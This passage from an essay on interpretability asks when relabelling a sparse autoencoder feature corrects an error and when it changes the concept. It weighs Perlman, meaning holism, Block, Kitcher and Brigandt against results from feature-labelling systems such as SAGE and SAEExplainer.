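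Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels and 11 per cent of those for stable features, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

More training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8 per cent. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference. In the standard type, which uses the penalty described at the start, fewer than 1 per cent of features were unstable. However, it rebuilt the activations less accurately than the type used in the main experiment, which keeps only the 64 most active features for each token. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports another way to make dictionaries more alike, and attributes the success of an earlier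 method to the dictionaries' shared starting weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Two dictionaries may therefore divide the same region into different features. A claim about the region could then hold for both dictionaries, even if a label for a single feature in one has no equivalent in the other.

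Whether a feature has reappeared also depends on how researchers compare features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish the similarity of two features' directions, $d_j$ and $d_k$, from the similarity of their activations, $h_j(x)$ and $h_k(x)$, over a large set of inputs $x$:

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

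Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a direction similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both dictionaries rebuild the model's activations perfectly. For example, a feature for horses by day and a feature for horses at night could have the same direction but never be active on the same picture. The difference is smaller when a feature splits into four equally important parts that keep its direction. Each part then matches the original perfectly by direction but has an activation similarity of only 0.5. They also compare features by their effects on the model's output, and the similarity of these effects can differ from the similarity of the features' directions.

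If a team retrains its autoencoder and finds the label "livestock" where "horse" used to be, it can't assume that it has relabelled the same feature. Feature 14,711 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 14,711 in the old one, and even a new feature with a closely matching direction may activate on different pictures.

### Whether there are true features to find

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions that each stand for one thing people can recognise, so a large enough dictionary could list everything the network represents. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from this weaker claim.

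One reason for doubt is that some steps in a computation may have no counterpart in the input or output. If part of a network counts how often it has repeated an operation, no collection of activating texts will make it obvious what the counter does. A system's behavior can also depend on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched many moves ahead, without any internal state that represents the reason. A direction that marks plural nouns in one computation may do something more specific in another, so a single label may not describe both uses.

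A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue suggests a more extreme possibility. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each of its parts responded to a mix such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided it had enough of these parts, neatly arranged. Training rewards the whole network's performance and needn't produce a part that detects only horses. If a part with this mix of responses were labelled "horse", it would make no sense to call its response to a cow an error, and adding cows to the label would do little to explain what the part does.

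But the evidence on stability suggests features aren't arbitrary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Something in the trained model must make many features reappear, which supports the idea that training produces some natural units. It doesn't show that each unit has a single meaning or that the units together cover everything the model does.

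Williams and colleagues question the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without assuming that only one of these levels is real. Splitting looks like a failure only if we assume that a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so different purposes may call for different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard the features in a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

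On this view, a feature is badly cut only relative to a purpose. Feature 6510 is good enough for a researcher who wants a rough idea of how the model handles spelling, but not for one who needs to find every word beginning with S. A label for feature 6510 can still be false, because although the choice of dictionary is partly up to the researcher, they don't get to choose whether the feature activates on "short". But they can't prove the label false with a feature from another dictionary unless there is independent evidence that the two features are the same.

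## Deciding whether a relabelling corrects an error or changes the concept

Perlman argues that no representation can be wrong, and that people who say they have found an error are doing something else. Perlman's account of what they are doing applies directly to relabelling.

### Perlman's account of apparent errors

According to *Conceptual Flux*, someone who identifies an "error" is replacing an old concept with a new one. Diedre, who took a wallaby for a kangaroo, had a concept that covered both animals. When she learns to tell them apart, she adopts a narrower one, and neither concept was ever false. People choose concepts that help them deal with the world, and also because others press them to think and speak alike. Perlman accepts this conclusion reluctantly. It doesn't make all labels equally acceptable, because a representation can still be good or bad for a particular purpose.

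Some relabellings fit this account well. A team might change "lorries" to "trucks" for American readers, or shorten "commas, full stops and question marks" to "punctuation" to save space. The new label is more convenient, but it doesn't reflect any discovery about the feature.

Perlman's account is less convincing for the label "coffee". Suppose a researcher uses the layer 29 feature in Llama 3.1 to find essays about coffee and gets funeral notices instead. On Perlman's account, the label was useless for this purpose but not false. But people use a label to predict what they will find, and this search went badly because the researcher expected the documents to mention coffee and they didn't. Perlman could treat that expectation as one more concept for the researcher to replace, but the reason for replacing it would again be the failed prediction, and it is hard to explain why the label was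 useless without it. If Perlman prefers to call the failure a lack of utility, an auditor can accept the phrase, because it describes what the auditor meant by a wrong label.

The account also has to apply to itself. If concepts are useful or useless but never true or false, philosophers who believe in misrepresentation aren't mistaken. They have a different concept of representation, which Perlman recommends replacing. Perlman can consistently offer the account as the more useful one. But usefulness depends on the purpose, and a concept of error is very useful for checking labels. By Perlman's standard, an auditor has a good reason to keep it, because it distinguishes a label that led to the wrong documents from one that merely went out of fashion.

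### Meaning holism

Meaning holism offers another argument that relabelling changes concepts. It holds that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so a change in one changes the rest. The usual argument for it, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), starts from the premise that some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning. If some are, all are, because nobody has found an uncontroversial way to separate those that count from those that don't. On this view, "squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a new belief about Australia slightly changes what "squirrel" means.

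On this view, a labeller who learns that the feature activates on "coffin" comes to mean something different by "coffee" and by every other word. The new label then can't contradict the old one, because no word means the same in both. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, call such consequences an "extravagant price". If holism is true, they argue, no two people share a belief, nobody can change their mind, and no statement can be refuted.

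Even if holism is true and every change of belief changes meanings, that doesn't show that a relabelling changed the concept instead of correcting an error. On this view, even learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changes meanings. Every relabelling would then change the concept, including the ones that anybody would call corrections. An auditor would still need to know which old labels had misled people.

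Holism also assumes that different patterns of use always produce different meanings, which is hard to establish. If use determines meaning and all uses are connected, a change in one use changes the facts that determine every word's meaning. But the meanings themselves may stay the same. Many patterns of use could give "coffee" the same meaning, just as many sets of exam marks have the same average.

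Holism may even favour treating a relabelling as a correction when a language model writes the labels. One holistic theory, often associated with language models, identifies a word's meaning with its distribution in a body of text. A model's meaning for "coffee" would then come from its training and stay the same as long as its weights do. If the same model writes "coffee" after seeing ten snippets and "words containing 'coff'" after seeing fifty, the new label reflects new evidence rather than a new concept. A holist could answer that the extra snippets in the prompt also change the model's internal state. They do, but if meaning depended on that state, "coffee" would mean something different in any two prompts, even when the labels were the same.

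### How labellers with different concepts can disagree

One labeller calls the layer 29 feature "coffee" and another calls it "words containing 'coff'", and they seem to disagree. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, explains why holistic role theories have trouble accounting for such disagreements. On these theories, if one person infers that a snake is dangerous from the fact that it rattles, and another doesn't, they mean different things by "snake", "rattling" and "dangerous". "Rattling snakes are dangerous" then means one thing to the person who accepts it and another to the person who rejects it, so they aren't disagreeing about the same claim.

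Perlman says that people with different concepts can still communicate if the concepts are similar enough for the differences not to matter in the context. This seems right, but it also means that the two labellers can still disagree. If they mean similar enough things by "funeral notice" and "activate", they can agree on a test. One expects the feature to stay inactive on a funeral notice that mentions a coffin, and the other expects it to activate, so they can't both be right.

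Block reaches a similar result with the two components of meaning described earlier. Narrow meaning can be holistic to any degree, because wide meaning, which depends on reference, determines what people are disagreeing about. Someone who once asserted "Toads cause warts" and now denies it may have changed the role of "toad" in their thinking. But both the assertion and the denial are about toads and warts, so this person now denies what they used to assert.

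One could object that if all the inferences someone draws are part of what their words mean, then "Toads cause warts" was true by definition when they accepted it, and its denial became true by definition when they changed their mind. Block replies that only wide meanings have truth conditions, so narrow meanings can't make anything true by definition.

A newer argument from Fodor and Lepore concerns how phrases get their meanings. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But its role in someone's thinking may also depend on a belief that brown cows are dangerous, which doesn't seem to come from either word, so they conclude that meaning can't be role. Applied to this example, Block's reply is that a holist can include "dangerous if brown" in the role of "cow", so that the phrase's role does depend on the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore can rule this out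 only by assuming that holism is false. The dispute therefore still depends on whether a holist can make sense of disagreement, and the two components give a reasonable answer to that.

Perlman objected that two-factor theories give no way to decide which component has priority when the two conflict. This matters less for labels, because the components are used to answer different questions. The narrow component helps explain why a labeller who had seen ten snippets about cafés wrote "coffee". An auditor who wants to know whether the feature responds to coffee needs the wide component. The auditor can tell that a coffin isn't coffee without settling what makes the English word "coffee" refer to coffee, which is still an open question.

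### Keeping the reference when beliefs change

Hilary Putnam and other philosophers of science argued that scientists with very different theories can contradict one another because their terms can refer to the same thing. People talked about gold long before anyone knew its atomic number, and when scientists discovered it, they learned something new about the same metal.

Labellers can tell more easily than historians of science whether an old and a new description are about the same thing. In a particular dictionary, "Feature 14,711" refers to the same direction whatever anyone believes about it. The old and new labels are therefore both claims about that direction, unless someone has retrained the autoencoder (see "Telling a wrong label from a misfiring feature").

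The phrases that people use in place of the number are harder to judge. Philip Kitcher's idea of reference potential can help with the team that has said "the coffee feature" for a year. A term's reference potential is the range of ways in which speakers fix its reference on different occasions. Kitcher's example is the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who called a gas "dephlogisticated air". Burning things supposedly gave off phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. When Priestley used the phrase to mean air without phlogiston, it referred to nothing, but when he used it for the gas he had collected and breathed, it referred to oxygen.

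The team's notes may use a label either as a name for a feature or as a description of it. In "the coffee feature was active in paragraph 3", the label can be just a name, and the sentence is true if that feature was active. In "the coffee feature was active, so the essay mentions coffee", the writer relies on the description, and the conclusion may be false. The team can therefore keep the notes that only name the feature and check those that draw conclusions from the description.

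Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses a weakness in Kitcher's approach. We, not the scientists of the time, pick out the beliefs that supposedly fixed the reference, and we do so with hindsight. A team that wants to defend its old notes could similarly decide that every doubtful entry used "coffee" as a nickname. The team can guard against this by checking what the writer of each note went on to conclude. If the next sentence is about the essay's subject, the writer wasn't using a nickname.

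### Individual meanings and shared concepts

A relabelling can change more than what the label refers to. Suppose the passages that activate a feature can all be described either as "harmful requests" or as "requests that the model refuses". The first label describes the requests and the second describes how the model responds to them, so they support different explanations of the feature. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, objects that reference potential misses such aspects of conceptual change and is hard to apply to actual cases.

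Brigandt (2004), in *Conceptual Role Semantics, the Theory Theory, and Conceptual Change*, separates two levels of meaning. An individual's meaning for a word consists of all the inferences and explanations in which that person uses it, so it differs from person to person. A shared concept is a cluster of similar individual meanings. A fly geneticist and a layman mean different things by "fly", but they share enough beliefs about flies, such as that they can fly, to explain how both can catch one.

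Fodor and others have objected that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning, which it is supposed to replace. Two people who both infer "animal" from "dog" make the same inference only if they mean the same by "animal", which a holist denies. Brigandt responds by comparing the words people use instead of their meanings, so two people count as making the same inference if they accept the same sentence. This suits labels well, since a label is a string of words and researchers can record which passages people apply it to.

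For Brigandt, two terms express different concepts if they support inferences or explanations that differ in a way that matters in the situation. If a team changes the label "insults" to "hostile remarks", a moderator who hides both may have no reason to treat this as a new concept, but a researcher counting insults would have a reason to. Whether the concept has changed can therefore depend on who is asking. Once someone has stated what the old label led them to predict, whether that prediction failed doesn't depend on who is asking in the same way.

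Brigandt also uses a field's goals to explain why its concepts change. Biologists have two concepts of homology, which is roughly a correspondence between parts of different organisms. Evolutionary and comparative biologists use one mainly to make inferences, and developmental biologists use the other to explain development. Neither group had to show that the other was wrong. A feature can likewise acquire several labels when one team wants to predict what activates it and another wants to explain what it does.

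### Four questions to ask

These arguments suggest an order in which to examine a relabelling:

1. Is it the same feature? If the dictionary has changed, the two labels may describe different things, and both may be true.
2. Did the old label, in its original sense, make a prediction that failed? The original sense is whatever the labeller wrote down at the time or, if there is no such record, the ordinary meaning of the words.
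3. Can the new label be stated in the old vocabulary? If the earlier labellers could have written it with the words and definitions they had, the relabelling doesn't need a new concept.
4. Did the purpose of labelling change? If it did, the old label has to be judged by the claims people made with it then, not by a standard that came later.

The fourth question helps prevent mistakes in answering the second. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding new concepts in a body of text from detecting concepts already chosen. It notes that there is no consensus on how to label features automatically and that the method should suit the task. Suppose a researcher looking for ideas about what makes headlines popular labels a feature "cats", meaning that headlines activating it tend to be about cats. If a colleague later uses the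 feature to filter for headlines about cats and it misses a third of them, the label was a bad guide for filtering, but it may still have been true as the researcher meant it.

The answers lead to different treatment of earlier findings:

| Answers | Verdict | What to do with earlier findings |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is different | Neither correction nor concept change | Keep them with the old feature |
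| Same feature, and the old label's prediction failed | Correction | Recheck those that relied on the prediction |
| Same feature, no failed prediction, and new words or definitions | Concept change | Translate them |
| Same feature, no failed prediction, and more detail in the old vocabulary | Refinement | Keep them, but don't read the extra detail into them |
| Same feature, a failed prediction, and new words or definitions | Both | Recheck them, then translate what survives |

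Correction and concept change can happen together. A researcher may discover that the label "horse" was false and, in the same week, start using a new classification of farm animals.

### Relabelling by experiment

Two recent systems offer useful cases because they replace labels after testing them. In the first, *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), several copies of GPT-5 with different roles work on one feature. The model proposes four explanations based on the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures whether it does. The model can then accept, reject or refine the explanation, or keep it and try a different text. A final step combines the accepted explanations, so a polysemantic feature can end up with more than one.

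Han and colleagues tested *SAGE* on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models, and compared its labels with those from Neuronpedia's usual method, which also used GPT-5. They measured generative accuracy, which is the share of sentences written by a language model from the label alone that activate the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum. *SAGE* did better in all twelve layers. In the last layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.12 for Neuronpedia's method. Its labels also predicted activations on new texts better in eleven of the twelve layers, though usually by a much smaller margin.

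The samples are small, but the comparison is useful here because GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels. It had more evidence when it wrote the second set, including evidence of its own failures, but its concept of English grammar had presumably not changed.

One feature had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It didn't activate on "won't" or "don't", and its new label covers only "can't". This is a correction, because "won't" is plainly a negative contraction and the earlier labellers could easily have written "can't". Another label covered multithreading and locks in computer code. The new version adds that the feature doesn't activate on the word "lock" in sentences about doors. This is only a refinement, because the old label was about code and gave no reason to expect activation in those sentences.

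The other system, *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), builds the correction into training. The researchers insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model to describe the feature. The model first learns from existing Neuronpedia labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features, and a second model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Further training makes the first model more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write one that scored clearly lower. The researchers then repeat this stage with candidates from the improved model.

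On 300 unseen features from each of six layers, *SAEExplainer* had the highest generative accuracy in every layer, at 27 to 58 per cent. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 16 to 38 per cent, and the better of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's labels scored 19 to 56 per cent. People also found its labels more helpful. Three annotators were given a label and two texts and asked to pick the text that activated the feature. Out of 50 features, where guessing would get 25 right, they averaged 43.7 with *SAEExplainer*'s labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the default labels.

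Even the best labels often failed. Generative accuracy mainly measures recall, so a label that names one strong trigger can score perfectly while leaving out most of the feature's activity. He et al. also found that giving the system more candidates to choose from raised generative accuracy but made the labels worse descriptions of the feature's effect on the model's output. They conclude that selecting for strong activation loses some of the broader meaning.

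### Two relabellings by SAEExplainer

GPT-5 labelled feature 31936 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The feature had zero activation on a test sentence with three such verbs, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it to colleagues. *SAEExplainer* described the feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing three invented titles of this kind produced an activation of 12.44, more than four times the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia.

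The feature is the same, "third-person singular" has kept its meaning, and the new label uses only words that the first labeller knew. If the old label meant that third-person singular verbs generally activate the feature, the prediction it implied failed. So this is a correction, with the small qualification that the old label was true of "hates", which is a third-person singular verb, but much too broad. Someone who had meant only "the words that activate this feature are verbs of this kind" could call the new label a refinement, but nobody searching for a verb feature would read the old label that way.

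The correction doesn't establish that the new label is right. The successful sentence contained both the word "Hates" and film titles, so it can't show whether the feature needs both to activate. Researchers could test the word alone with "She hates Mondays", in text unrelated to films, and a title without the word with "The Dog Loves Mondays".

The other case, feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, is less clear. The old label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML button scored zero, while a text about the programming language Dart scored 135.54. The new label names Dart and some of its libraries. As a claim about web development in general, the old label failed on a very ordinary example. But it also included "programming instructions", which Dart code contains, so it was vague enough to cover the right answer along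 with many wrong ones.

Dart was already an ordinary programming term, so the new label didn't need a new concept. Whether it corrects the old label depends on how people used that label. An auditor who read "web development" and expected the feature to detect HTML needs to recheck a finding. Someone who took the label to mean "something to do with code" was right but learned very little from it.

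A more specific label isn't always a better one. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was first labelled "HTML tags and their attributes", but none of the texts written from that label activated the feature strongly. After one round of training, the explainer narrowed the label to the opening tag for a table footnote, and again no text activated the feature strongly. After the second round, it changed the label to the tags for superscript text, and every test text activated the feature strongly. The first relabelling replaced one failed label with another, so researchers need to test the new label as well as the old one before they call a change a correction.

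### When a category has a new definition

The audit found no active "deception" feature, but researchers later gave that label to a feature that had been active at the time. Suppose that the feature's old label was "leaving out relevant facts", and that between the audit and the relabelling, the company widened its definition of deception to include misleading omissions as well as deliberately false statements.

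The researchers can decide what happened by grading the same passages by both definitions. Suppose the feature activates on 500 passages. If 40 of them count as deception by the old definition and 450 by the new one, the change in definition explains the relabelling. The audit didn't miss a deception feature as its report defined deception, and "leaving out relevant facts" may still be an accurate description. But if 430 of the 500 already counted as deception by the old definition, the feature mostly responded to deliberately false statements, and the audit missed a deception feature because of the old label.

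This comparison works only if someone kept the old definition. The same people or the same model must also grade the passages both times, because otherwise the effect of a stricter grader could look like a change of definition. The passages should include some that don't activate the feature, since a change of definition may also affect the label's recall.

### Features that need a new word

Sometimes no existing phrase fits a feature well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so understanding AI requires new words. For example, OpenAI researchers called one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment$_M$", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from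 what people mean by sentiment.

Critics can reply that a long enough description in ordinary English would work instead of a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having no word for a house and having to describe one every time. So the answer to the third of the four questions may be that the old vocabulary can express the new label, but only in a description too long for anyone to use.

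Changing "sentiment" to "sentiment$_M$" changes the concept, and it may also correct an error. If the neuron had ignored sarcastic reviews that people clearly recognise as negative, a prediction based on "sentiment" would have failed. But until somebody explains which texts "sentiment$_M$" covers, we can't use it to make predictions, and it is no more informative than "whatever activates this neuron".

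A new word can acquire a testable definition. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. The training examples might all be very short answers. The researchers then ask the model what the word means and put its definition into the prompt in place of the word. If the definition is good, the model should behave as it did with the word.

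The researchers tested new words for seven kinds of answer, including flattering, incorrect and very short ones. They measured how far each prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. The new words covered 92 per cent of the distance on average, and the model's longer definitions covered 83 per cent. For answers that overuse the word "like", the new word covered 103 per cent but the definition covered only 32. That definition described the word's effect poorly, so a label for a wholly new concept can be wrong even though it has no earlier definition to contradict.

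These words name behaviours that the researchers chose, not autoencoder features, but a similar test could work for features. The experiment also showed a problem with letting models write and grade labels. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

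A label such as "lack" could therefore score well with two different models and still mislead human readers, because the models would use the word in their own sense, much as Perlman describes, while people would read it in the ordinary sense. Human graders should help score any label that people will rely on.

### Rechecking and translating

Relabelling a feature doesn't change the activations researchers have already recorded. After a correction, the AI-text detector would still give the student's essay the same verdict, because it calculates the verdict from activations without using the labels, and only the stated reason would change. But when researchers look at what the feature responds to, they may find that the detector relied on something irrelevant, which would cast doubt on the verdict too.

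A finding that uses a false label can still be true. If the "coffee" feature also responds to "coffin", a researcher who used it on restaurant reviews may still have found reviews that mention coffee, since few restaurant reviews mention coffins. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) similarly argues that phlogiston theory in chemistry correctly described some of the world's causal structure, although it was wrong about phlogiston. Researchers can therefore start by rechecking the findings that depended on the part of the label that was wrong, such as those from searches of texts in which "coffin" is common.

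After a concept change, old findings need to be restated using the old definition. In the audit, "no deception feature was active" becomes "no feature labelled as responding to deliberately false statements was active". Reading the original sentence with the new definition would attribute to the auditor a claim about omissions that the audit never made. If the company now wants to know about omissions, it has to search the stored activations again, or rerun the model if nobody stored them. Recording each label's date and definition, along with the feature's number and dictionary, makes this work much easier.
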